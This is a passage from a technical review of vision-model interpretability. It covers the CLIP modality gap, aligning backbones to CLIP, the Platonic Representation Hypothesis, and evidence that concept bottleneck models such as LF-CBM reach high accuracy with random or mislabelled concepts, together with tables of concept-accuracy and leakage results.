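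More recent experiments show that these offsets affect predictions. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the two centres in CLIP and the related SigLIP models. Subtracting the images' average along that direction adds a constant to each class's score. This changed 27% of zero-shot predictions and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%. Subtracting the entire average from both images and texts instead raised accuracy by 2.5 points. A plausible reason for the difference is that only the second operation removes the shared average direction.

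Moving the two centres together is not enough either. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, shifted image and text vectors towards each other by increasing amounts on ten datasets. The gap shrank steadily, but accuracy rose and then fell as predictions became concentrated in a few classes. When each side moves halfway, the centres coincide, but before any rescaling a class with text vector t keeps an offset of ½(v̄ + t̄) · t, where v̄ and t̄ are the average image and text vectors, so some classes still have an advantage. The shift favours classes according to how their text vectors lie relative to the gap. At the halfway point, this position relative to the gap had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images assigned to each class.

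Canizales and colleagues deal with the gap by centring the image and concept vectors separately, as SpLiCE does. How much this matters depends on the use. LF-CBM already subtracts each concept's average, and a retrieval threshold of three standard deviations above the mean in effect does the same. The AUROC test compares images on one attribute at a time, so a constant offset has no effect on dot products and can affect cosines only because the predicted vectors differ in length. Such offsets can, however, determine the outcome of zero-shot classification and of any ranking of concepts within an image.

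### A separate map for each part of a transformer

An aligner for the final features can't show which part of the network a concept comes from. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) extends the method to the parts of a vision transformer. The attention heads and other blocks each add a vector to a running total, so the final features can be written as a sum of contributions, c₁ + c₂ + … . The paper's algorithm recovers these contributions by tracing the network's calculations backwards.

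Their method, CompAlign, gives each contribution c_i its own linear map f_i and minimises

1 − cos(Σ_i f_i(c_i), v) + λ Σ_i ‖f_iᵀ f_i − I‖

averaged over images. The first two terms bring the sum of the mapped contributions close to CLIP's vector v in direction. The last term penalises maps that are not orthogonal, that is, maps that do more than rotate or reflect the space.

The penalty is there because CLIP's vector constrains only the sum. If one attention head responds strongly to shape and weakly to texture, an unrestricted map could shrink the shape signal and enlarge the texture signal, while the maps for other heads compensated. The sum would still match CLIP's vector, but the description of that head would be wrong. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that preserving the relative strength of features, within and between components, requires every map to be an orthogonal map times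 a common constant.

They tested the method on DeiT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For each component, they ranked the ImageNet classes by how much the component's output varied along each class's direction, and kept the top ten. They did this twice, first taking the directions from the weights of DeiT's own classifier and then from CLIP's text vectors after alignment. The match rate is the share of class names that appear in both lists.

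| Maps | Match rate | Cosine distance from CLIP's image vector |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 8.0% | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 15.5% | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty (CompAlign) | 18.5% | 0.17 |

Most of the improvement in the match rate came from using separate maps. This is a good comparison because the reference list comes from the backbone's own classifier, not CLIP. Two random lists of ten out of 1,000 classes would share 1% of their names on average, so even the single map is well above chance. For a typical component, fewer than two of CompAlign's ten names match exactly, although some of the others are close in meaning.

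The cosine distances make the fit look better than it is. If pairs of images have an average cosine similarity of 0.47, as in *Mind the Gap*, the average image vector has a length of √0.47, or 0.69. A map that ignored the image and always returned this average would have a cosine distance of 0.31. This baseline depends on the images and the CLIP model, but the single map's distance of 0.23 is much closer to it than to a perfect fit. R² avoids this problem because always predicting the average gives an R² of 0.

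It is also odd that the penalty improved the distance, because extra restrictions can't improve the best possible fit to the training images. Either the unpenalised maps had not finished training, which is likely after at most one pass through 50,000 images, or they had overfitted and the distance was measured on other images. Longer training or more data might change the comparison between the last two rows.

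### Why separately trained networks can be aligned

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that diverse networks store information in similar ways. As further evidence, they reduced each network's features to the 40 directions of greatest variation (its principal components) and fitted aligners between these reduced features. Within several groups of networks, each component of one network mostly predicted the component of the same rank in another. This held for CLIP models and for ResNets trained with or without labels, but not for supervised vision transformers.

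The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) offers a general explanation. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one network learns from images and another from text. If so, a map between the representations of any two capable networks should be easy to find.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact of network size. Common similarity measures give higher values for longer feature vectors even when the two networks have nothing in common, and deeper networks get higher best-match scores because they have more pairs of layers to choose from. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of images and captions to measure how much similarity arises by chance.

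Gröger and colleagues then compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two networks give each sample the same nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which samples are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

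You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that this conclusion mixes up scale and distance. They compared the shortest network of links that joins all the samples in each representation, which describes the whole dataset rather than just neighbourhoods. The overlap between these networks also remained after the correction and generally grew with model size. Agreement fell sharply when they also required similar distances. Under a rule that gives a shared link a weight of 0.39 if its lengths in the two representations differ by 10%, about 39% of the local agreement and 35% of the global agreement remained.

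An affine aligner works only if CLIP's vector can be linearly decoded from the backbone's features, and neither result directly shows whether it can. Suppose a backbone encodes everything in CLIP's vector and also, much more strongly, the lighting of the photograph. Its distances and nearest neighbours would mostly reflect lighting and would disagree with CLIP's, but an affine map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it could discard the lighting and recover CLIP's vector perfectly. Conversely, two networks could agree on every neighbour even though one representation is a nonlinear distortion of the other, which no affine map can undo.

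*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a single orthogonal map aligns the image vectors of independently trained contrastive models. An orthogonal map preserves all distances, so this is a much stricter kind of agreement than an affine map requires. The map learned from images also improved the alignment of the models' text vectors. All of these models learned to match images with text, so the finding may not extend to a backbone trained only on ImageNet labels.

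Other networks represent concepts that CLIP-like models may lack. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which looks for concepts shared by several networks, found some that were active only in DINOv2, a vision network trained without text. They concerned depth, perspective and geometric features such as corners. An aligner is trained only to predict CLIP's vector, so it may discard such features if they don't help with that prediction. A low aligned score for "a corner" would therefore be poor evidence that DINOv2 does not represent corners.

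*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the hypothesis on philosophical grounds. It accepts that networks may converge on a shared statistical model of their data but rejects the inference that they are converging on a single underlying reality. It argues that without an independent account of what determines a representation's content, the hypothesis may count spurious correlation as genuine representation.

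Text-to-concept may succeed mainly by predicting the typical CLIP vector for each ImageNet category. This could produce a good part of the R² and most of the retained accuracy, even if the two networks' features had little else in common. The aligner is fitted and tested on ImageNet photographs, and most of its backbones learned to separate ImageNet's categories or to group similar ImageNet images. CLIP's vectors also differ a great deal between images of different categories, such as woodpeckers and lemons. Computing R² separately within each class would test this explanation, because an aligner that predicted only the class average would score 0.

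## Why task accuracy does not show that the concepts were learned

A classifier can be accurate even if its concept layer has not learned the named concepts. The ImageNet LF-CBM built by Oikarinen and colleagues classifies 71.95% of test images correctly, compared with 76.13% for the original ResNet-50. Its classifier receives only 4,505 concept scores, and each class uses about 30 of them. This accuracy suggests that the scores contain most of the information needed to distinguish the classes.

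The scores do carry most of that information, but the outputs of a linear layer can carry it whatever concepts they are named after, even when the layer's weights are random.

### What a random layer can pass on

Srivastava and colleagues proved this for a projection layer W_c whose weights are independent draws from a normal distribution and are never trained. A linear classifier on the layer's k outputs tries to reproduce a class score that an ordinary linear classifier computes from the features, w · f(x) + b. Its expected squared error E(k) satisfies

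E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d

E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here d is the number of backbone features, w is the list of the ordinary classifier's weights on them, and λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The error is an average over images and random draws of W_c, with the best possible final weights for each draw. The theorem assumes that no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others.

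The case k ≥ d has a short proof. W_c has k rows and d columns, and with random entries the columns are linearly independent with probability 1. A matrix W⁺ therefore exists for which W⁺W_c is the identity matrix. Let the final classifier use the weights w̃ = (W⁺)ᵀw and keep the constant b. Then

w̃ · W_c f(x) + b = w · W⁺W_c f(x) + b = w · f(x) + b

which is the original score for every image. With fewer outputs than features, the classifier can reproduce only the part of w that lies in the space spanned by the rows of W_c. For a random space, that part has on average k/d of the squared length of w, which is where the factor 1 − k/d comes from.

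For example, suppose a backbone has two features, z₁ and z₂, and scores the class "woodpecker" as 2z₁ + z₂. Two random outputs get arbitrary names:

- "a red head" = z₁ + 2z₂
- "a hat" = −z₁ + z₂

Subtracting the second output from the first gives 2z₁ + z₂, the original score. An image with features (3, 1) has outputs of 5 and −2, so its score is still 5 + 2 = 7. An LF-CBM-style explanation would credit 5 points to "a red head" and 2 points to "NOT a hat". It would look sensible, although neither output has anything to do with heads or hats.

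A single output loses some of the original score. If the two features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the best classifier using only "a red head" misses 36% of the variance in that score, and the best one using only "a hat" misses 90%. A random direction misses 50% on average.

The proof for k ≥ d requires only linearly independent columns, so it covers trained layers too. LF-CBM's ImageNet layer has more than twice as many outputs as the ResNet-50 has features. If its columns are independent, the outputs contain all the information in the 2,048 features, whether or not they match the concepts they are named after. That would help explain why removing the 0.45 filter hardly changed LF-CBM's accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues got the same result on ImageNet for three of their other filters, even though removing one of them raised the number of concepts from 4,380 to 5,347.

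However, the theorem does not directly apply to LF-CBM's final classifier, which allows only 25 to 35 weights per class. Exact recovery generally needs as many weights per class as there are backbone features, or 2,048 for a ResNet-50.

### When fewer outputs are enough

The number of random outputs may not have to reach d. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, construct a classifier that recovers the backbone's original predictions exactly from K random outputs, under three assumptions:

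- The feature vectors all lie in an m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional feature space.
- The backbone's own classifier is linear, apart from the final softmax.
- The projection P is a random Gaussian matrix with K ≥ m, optionally followed by an invertible function such as tanh.

Let the columns of U be m perpendicular directions that span the subspace. Every feature vector is then Uz for some shorter list z of m numbers, and the random outputs are c = PUz. Because PU has at least as many rows as columns, its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z from c. The new classifier rebuilds the features and applies the original weights W_g:

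h(c) = softmax(W_g U (PU)⁺ c)

If an invertible function follows the projection, the classifier h undoes it first. Otherwise, h is an ordinary linear classifier, like the one in LF-CBM.

In the two-feature example, suppose z₁ is twice z₂ in every image. The output "a red head" is then 4z₂ and the original woodpecker score is 5z₂, so multiplying the output by 1.25 gives the score exactly. One random output is now enough to recover the score, even though there are two features.

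Real features are unlikely to lie exactly in a flat subspace, so Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider features on a curved surface. They use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which concerns how well random projections preserve distances. The number of outputs needed then grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with d. This result is less relevant to LF-CBM because recovering the original features may take a nonlinear classifier.

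Their experiments support the general idea. As they added random outputs on CIFAR-100, the accuracy of a linear classifier approached that of a model with no bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the original features with less error. Trained concept layers, including LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, did only marginally better than random layers of the same size.

Random words, like random numbers, can work in place of meaningful concepts. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) replaced bird attributes written by GPT-3 with strings of one to five random English words. The two lists gave about the same accuracy on CUB with 512 phrases, but the accuracy of the random words fell sharply with 64.

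### Limiting each class to five concepts

That drop suggests that accuracy could still be a useful measure if the number of concepts is strictly limited, because random concepts seem to work only in large numbers. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose a metric called the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final classifier. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts.

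To reach this limit, they start with a penalty on the classifier's weights strong enough to leave very few nonzero. They relax it step by step until the NEC is close to the target, then delete the smallest remaining weights to meet it exactly. The random baseline goes through the same process, so training can still select the most useful outputs for each class from hundreds or thousands of random ones. The table shows task accuracy at an NEC of 5.

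| Dataset | Backbone | Random layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP's ResNet-50 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP's ResNet-50 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet | CLIP's ResNet-50 | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB | CLIP's ResNet-50 | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

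In the first five rows, the limit works as intended and the trained layers beat the random one, often by a wide margin. In the last row, the random layer beats LF-CBM by 15 percentage points. Srivastava and colleagues give no error bars, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Across three training runs of the original LF-CBM on CUB, the standard deviation was only 0.29 points.

The margins also depend on the limit on concepts per class. Srivastava and colleagues report average accuracy over limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Without the result for 5, the average for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 is 66.1% with the random layer and 69.4% with LF-CBM, so the gap shrinks from 19 points at a limit of 5 to about 3 over the limits from 10 to 30. On CUB with the bird-trained backbone, the random layer averages 74.3% over those limits, the same accuracy that Oikarinen and colleagues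 reported for LF-CBM with 25 to 35 concepts per class.

*Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) still compares methods at an NEC limit of about 30, with prediction accuracy as the main metric. On a backbone trained for the task, that limit is too loose for accuracy to distinguish meaningful concepts from random ones.

### Why random concepts do so well on CUB

The two CUB rows use the same photographs and 512 random outputs each. Changing the backbone raises the random layer's accuracy from 25.37% to 68.91%, probably because the ResNet-18 has already learned to separate the 200 species. Training a classifier tends to bring the features of same-class images together and push different classes apart. A random weighted sum of such features will be similar for most photographs of one species and different for many other species.

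In the ideal case, a single random output would be enough. Suppose it always equals 1 for woodpeckers, 2 for sparrows and 4 for gulls. A linear classifier can give a species with the value μ the score 2μq − μ², where q is the output for the image. The three scores are

- woodpecker: 2q − 1
- sparrow: 4q − 4
- gull: 8q − 16

For a sparrow, q = 2 and the scores are 3, 4 and 0, so the classifier picks the right species. The same rule works for 200 species, because the score is always highest for the species whose value is closest to q. The only "concept" each class uses would then be a random number.

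Features of real photographs vary within a species, so the values overlap between species and the classifier needs several outputs to tell them apart. It needs fewer when the backbone separates the classes better. Results on the other datasets are consistent with this. At an NEC of 5, the random layer keeps 90% of the original model's accuracy on CUB (68.91% compared with 76.70%) and 54% on ImageNet with the ImageNet-trained backbone. On Places365, where the backbone learned ImageNet's categories instead of scenes, the random layer reaches only 17.57%, or 36% of the original model's accuracy. These comparisons also differ in dataset and architecture, so a cleaner test would train the same ResNet-18 once on CUB and once on other images, then put the same random layer on both.

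It is less clear why LF-CBM does worse than random numbers. It may have fewer outputs to choose from, since its published CUB model had 211 concepts. Another possible reason is that CLIP gives similar scores to many bird phrases, so five of LF-CBM's outputs may repeat much of the same information, while random directions seldom overlap much. Neither explanation would make the random outputs more meaningful than LF-CBM's, so a measure that ranks them higher on CUB cannot be measuring how meaningful the outputs are.

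### Can a strict limit be repaired?

An alternative test is whether a model beats the random layer on the same backbone. VLG-CBM does so in every row of the table. However, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that VLG-CBM still leaks class information, because its detector searches only for concepts listed for the image's class. Some of its lead over the random layer may therefore come from outputs that are named after a species' features but detect the species itself.

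In the extreme case of this, which would score best, the rows of W_c are the original bird classifier's weights for the 200 species, and each output is named after some feature of its species, such as "a red head" for the red-headed woodpecker. The final classifier then needs only one weight per class to match the original accuracy of 76.70%, since each "concept" is just a class score with a misleading name. Tightening the limit makes the problem worse, because class detectors need the fewest weights.

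Limiting the NEC does make explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class in models trained on CUB. This changed 49.21% of predictions for an LF-CBM trained without the limit, but only 0.12% for a VLG-CBM trained with an NEC of 5. A list of the top five concepts can therefore leave out much of what determines an ordinary LF-CBM's decision. De Santis and colleagues extend the limit to individual decisions with a measure they call the number of contributing concepts. Both measures describe how many outputs a decision uses, which is useful to know even if the outputs are misnamed.

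### Information leakage

Researchers use the term "information leakage" when concept scores carry information that the named concepts do not. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C_i be the true label for concept i, Ĉ_i the model's representation of that concept, and Y the class. Then

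- task leakage means I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)
- inter-concept leakage means I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j) for another concept j.

Suppose a dataset has four equally common species, two of which have red heads. A true yes/no label for "a red head" narrows the species from four to two, which is one bit of information. A graded score with a different value for each species identifies the species, which is two bits. The extra bit is task leakage. A threshold on the score could still separate red heads from other heads perfectly, so leakage can occur even when the concept prediction is correct.

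Leakage can also be measured in terms of accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as how far a model's task accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. The true labels for LF-CBM's GPT-3 concepts are unknown, but CUB has human labels for its own attributes. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trained several classifiers on the human labels of individual photographs for 112 attributes. The best classifier identified only 37.5% of the birds, while a standard concept bottleneck model trained on species-level labels for the same attributes reached 72.64%.

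Leakage explains only part of the 35-point difference. Only one person labelled each photograph, often with mistakes, and a yes/no label omits details that a graded score could legitimately include, such as the shade of a colour. The audit therefore treats 37% as the middle of a plausible range instead of a ceiling. Still, the model's accuracy is almost double what the best classifier could achieve from the human labels.

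To find where the extra information enters, the audit varied how much of the image each feature could depend on. In the table, concept accuracy is agreement with species-level labels, and species accuracy is the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to the frozen concept scores.

| Image area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
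| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points but species accuracy by 29. Much of the class information in the ResNet-50's scores therefore seems to come from outside the small area where a feature such as beak colour would be visible. As acknowledged in the audit, changing the backbone may have had other effects.

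Another comparison kept the 33-pixel backbone and added the species to the training objective. Species accuracy rose from 42.8% to 55.0%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Choosing by task accuracy alone would therefore have favored the model with lower concept accuracy. LF-CBM avoids this source of leakage because it trains its projection layer without class labels, but it can still pick up class information from the backbone's features and CLIP's scores.

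Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful. Concept lists are rarely complete, and a model that needs to recognise reptiles but has no concept for "scales" has to get that information elsewhere. Removing all leakage would make the model less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that, with suitable training, a leaky model can still respond properly when a person corrects its concepts. This is a reasonable defence of building such models, but it gives no reason to credit their accuracy to the named concepts, since on this view some of the accuracy comes from other information.

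### What accuracy does measure

Task accuracy measures how much class information passes from the backbone through the concept scores in a form the final classifier can use. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained a sparse classifier directly on the backbone's features, with the same 25 to 35 weights per class as LF-CBM, so their results let us separate the effect of the concept layer from that of the sparse classifier.

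| Dataset | Standard model | Sparse classifier on features | LF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

On ImageNet, LF-CBM loses 4.2 points of accuracy. About 1.8 of them come from making the classifier sparse, and the other 2.4 from inserting the concept layer.

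Adding the concept layer makes the sparse classifier more accurate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365. The layer cannot have added information about the image, since it computes its scores entirely from the backbone's features. But each score combines many features, so a classifier that uses 30 scores can draw on far more features than one that uses 30 individual features directly. The backbone was also not trained on the classes in these three datasets, so its individual features are probably less suited to telling those classes apart.

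Training on CLIP's scores does seem to help on Places365, where the random layer averaged 28.62% over limits of 5 to 30 concepts per class, compared with LF-CBM's 43.68%. The trained directions evidently make information about scenes easier to use. They could do this by detecting the named concepts or other things that vary with the scene, and the accuracy would be the same in both cases.

The concept names have no effect on accuracy after training. If someone shuffled all 4,505 names in the ImageNet model, "a hat" might label the output trained for "a citrus fruit", but every prediction would stay the same and the accuracy would still be 71.95%. Someone could detect the change only by comparing the scores with the contents of the images. Schmalwasser and colleagues made this comparison on synthetic images with known concepts. An LF-CBM trained on CLIP's scores classified 99% of the images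 correctly but got only 56% of the concepts right.

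## Whether the predicted concept scores are correct

Measuring concept accuracy requires labels for what the images show. These labels come from people or, for synthetic images, from the program that drew the images. A predicted score can be wrong because CLIP is wrong about the image or because the projection layer fails to reproduce CLIP's score.

### Two errors that can cancel or add up

Let q be the predicted score, p CLIP's score and c the correct score, all on the same scale. Then

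q − c = (q − p) + (p − c)

The first term on the right is the copying error, and the second is CLIP's own error. Suppose a red-headed woodpecker has turned its head out of view, so the correct score for "a red head" is −0.5. CLIP responds to the species and gives 1.5, an error of +2. If the projection layer outputs 0.5, its copying error is −1 and the total error is +1. If it outputs 2.5, the copying error is +1 and the total error is +3.

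Both outputs differ from CLIP's score by the same amount, but one is much closer to the truth. LF-CBM's 0.45 filter measures only similarity to CLIP, so it doesn't distinguish between them. We also can't tell whether the layer copied CLIP's mistake or made its own when it gave the strainer a score of 2.70 for "a hat" without CLIP's own score for that photograph.

### Ratings of the top ten images

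Oikarinen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge all 4,505 concept neurons in their ImageNet model, with three ratings per neuron. Each rater saw the ten validation images that most activated the neuron and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the concept name matched the images. For comparison, raters also judged the 2,048 features of the ResNet-50 backbone, using names from CLIP-Dissect.

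The crowdworkers' ratings averaged 3.91 for the concept neurons and 3.65 for the backbone features. They agreed or strongly agreed with the name in 76.4% of ratings for the concept neurons and 65.2% for the backbone features. Four of the researchers then each rated 100 neurons per model without knowing which model each neuron came from. Their ratings averaged 3.66 and 3.30, lower than the crowdworkers' 3.93 and 3.68 for the same neurons. Both groups rated the concept neurons higher, but the researchers' average for them was below "agree".

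Ten images are 0.02% of the 50,000-image validation set. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 show a concept. A neuron that puts ten of them at the top and ranks the other 490 at random would get perfect ratings, but its AUC over the whole set would be 0.51, barely above chance. The ratings also don't test low scores, which LF-CBM uses as evidence that a concept is absent.

In a second task, raters compared two explanations of the same prediction, each a list of five concept names, and chose the more reasonable one. About 64% preferred LF-CBM's explanation to one from the ordinary ResNet-50 with CLIP-Dissect names. Every model in the study had classified all 350 images correctly, so the task could not include a case like the strainer.

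### Tests against expert labels

Checking scores on all images takes labels for every concept. Debole and colleagues used three datasets that have them:

- Shapes3D, rendered scenes with 42 concepts such as "red wall", where the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object
- CelebA, photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts such as glasses or a beard, where the task is to predict gender
- CUB, with its 112 bird attributes.

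All models used the datasets' own concept names instead of a list from a language model. Besides LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, the comparison included LaBo, which feeds CLIP's scores straight into the final classifier, and a standard concept bottleneck model trained on the human labels.

Debole and colleagues measured four properties of the concept scores. The first is concept AUC, averaged over concepts.

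The second, leakage, compares the predicted concepts with the true ones as predictors of the class. The concepts are put in order, starting with those least correlated with the class. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on up to all k, one linear classifier learns from the predicted concepts and another from the true ones. The gap is the first classifier's F1 score minus the second's, and

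leakage = Σ max(gap, 0) / (k · Z)

where Z is 1 minus the average F1 score from the true concepts. With two concepts, F1 scores of 0.7 and 0.8 from the predictions and 0.4 and 0.8 from the truth, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, Z is 0.4, and the leakage is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

Disentanglement measures whether each output helps predict one true concept or several. A random forest predicts the true concepts from the outputs, and the method records how much each output contributes to each prediction. An output that helps predict only one concept scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. If there are two concepts and an output's contributions are split 90/10 between them, it scores 0.53.

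The last measure, unwanted correlation, repeats this analysis with the true concepts as inputs and calculates how much the contributions differ. A score of 0 means the outputs relate to the concepts exactly as the true labels do.

| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept AUC | Leakage | Disentanglement | Unwanted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
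| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| CUB | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
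| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

LF-CBM nearly matches or beats the model trained on human labels at every task, but its concept predictions are far worse. On CUB, LF-CBM has a task score of 0.68 and a concept AUC of 0.25, compared with 0.69 and 0.91 for the model trained on human labels.

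The figures in the AUC column appear to be areas under the precision-recall curve, since an ordinary AUC of 0.25 would be much worse than guessing. Chance level for that measure is the share of positive labels. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that share as 14% for Shapes3D, 22% for CelebA and 20% for CUB. It also gives ordinary AUCs for LF-CBM of 0.72 on Shapes3D, 0.68 on CelebA and 0.45 on CUB, so LF-CBM's predictions of bird concepts are at about chance level by either measure.

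LaBo helps separate the two errors because it uses CLIP's scores directly and so has no copying error. In the follow-up, LaBo's AUCs are 0.72, 0.66 and 0.66. LF-CBM does about as well on the first two datasets, where its backbone in the earlier study was CLIP's own image encoder, so most of the error there must come from CLIP. On CUB, the backbone is a ResNet-18 trained on birds, and LF-CBM falls well below LaBo, which suggests that copying added more errors.

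The expert vocabulary may put LF-CBM at an unfair disadvantage. It includes terse phrases such as "buff upperparts" and "size small", which CLIP may handle worse than the descriptions GPT-3 writes. Debole and colleagues also switched off concept filtering to keep the vocabulary complete, so LF-CBM retained neurons it would normally delete.

Debole and colleagues conclude in their abstract that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated, but the correlation depends on the measure of quality. Across the twelve rows above, concept AUC has a correlation of 0.97 with disentanglement, −0.29 with leakage and 0.23 with task F1. Accurate concepts are usually well separated, but they can still leak. For example, the model trained on human labels has a leakage of 0.41 on CelebA, much of it through "big lips" and "bald".

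Low leakage isn't always a good sign either. Debole and colleagues warn that a model that predicts the class poorly will show little leakage. This probably explains VLG-CBM's leakage of 0.06 on Shapes3D, where its task F1 is only 0.52. On CUB, the true attributes are enough to identify the species, so the predicted ones can't do much better.

### Why random mistakes can average out

Schmalwasser and colleagues examined when a layer can learn a concept correctly from imperfect labels. For squared error or cross-entropy, without a penalty on the weights, training on CLIP's labels ends when the copying error averages to zero against every backbone feature f_j:

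E[(q − p) f_j] = 0

Here E is the average over images. Training on correct labels would end when E[(q − c) f_j] = 0. Splitting q − c into its two parts gives

E[(q − c) f_j] = E[(q − p) f_j] + E[(p − c) f_j] = E[(p − c) f_j]

The layer trained on CLIP's labels is also the best one for the correct labels if CLIP's errors average to zero when multiplied by each feature. This can hold even when many labels are wrong, as long as the errors can't be predicted from the features.

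Suppose a backbone has two uncorrelated features, each equal to 1 or −1. The first indicates sky and the second clouds, so the correct direction for "clouds" is (0, 1). If CLIP's score for "clouds" is off by 0.5 up or down at random, regression on enough images still gives (0, 1) because the errors average out. The layer's scores then differ from CLIP's, but they are correct. If CLIP instead adds 0.5 whenever there is sky and subtracts 0.5 whenever there isn't, the errors are just as large, but regression gives (0.5, 1). This direction is tilted 27 degrees towards sky, and training on more images does not correct it. In the extreme case, CLIP always gives "sky" and "clouds" the same score, so the neurons for the two concepts have identical targets and neither neuron's output distinguishes a clear sky from a cloudy one.

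Randomly flipped yes/no labels don't quite meet the condition, because a flip lowers a 1 and raises a 0, so the error depends on the correct label. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 when the concept is present and 0.25 when it is absent. Least squares then learns the correct direction at half its length, which leaves the ranking of images unchanged.

### Results on images with known concepts

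The proof does not cover LF-CBM's cosine-cubed loss, but Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested LF-CBM on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. The backbone was a small convolutional network, and the task was to identify the combination of these properties, such as a red striped square, from 36 possibilities.

They classified the images in two ways. One used a classifier trained on the predicted concepts, as usual. The other used the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, so it could not compensate for wrong concept scores.

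| Source of labels | Agreement with those labels | Agreement with the truth | Accuracy with the correct rule | Accuracy with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth with 25% random errors (LF-CBM) | 75% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 79% | 56% | 54% | 99% |
| DINOv3 (LF-CBM) | 85% | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 74% | 85% | 4% | 100% |

The first two columns of figures show the two errors. A quarter of the noisy labels are wrong, so a perfect concept detector would agree with only 75% of them, as the first model does. The model trained on CLIP's labels agrees with its training labels slightly more often but is wrong about the images far more often. This difference barely shows in the results of a trained classifier.

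CLIP's 56% is hard to reconcile with its 54% under the correct rule, because a model whose yes/no answers were each little better than chance would rarely get shape, colour and texture all right. A likely explanation is that the scores rank the concepts within an image fairly well, but the cut-off for counting a concept as present is wrong, since LF-CBM's loss does not set one.

Grounding DINO has the opposite problem. It labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but missed many other concepts. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute this to the gap between its training photographs and geometric shapes on a white background. Because each image lacks most of the concepts, a model that usually predicts "absent" can reach 85% accuracy and still be useless for naming the object.

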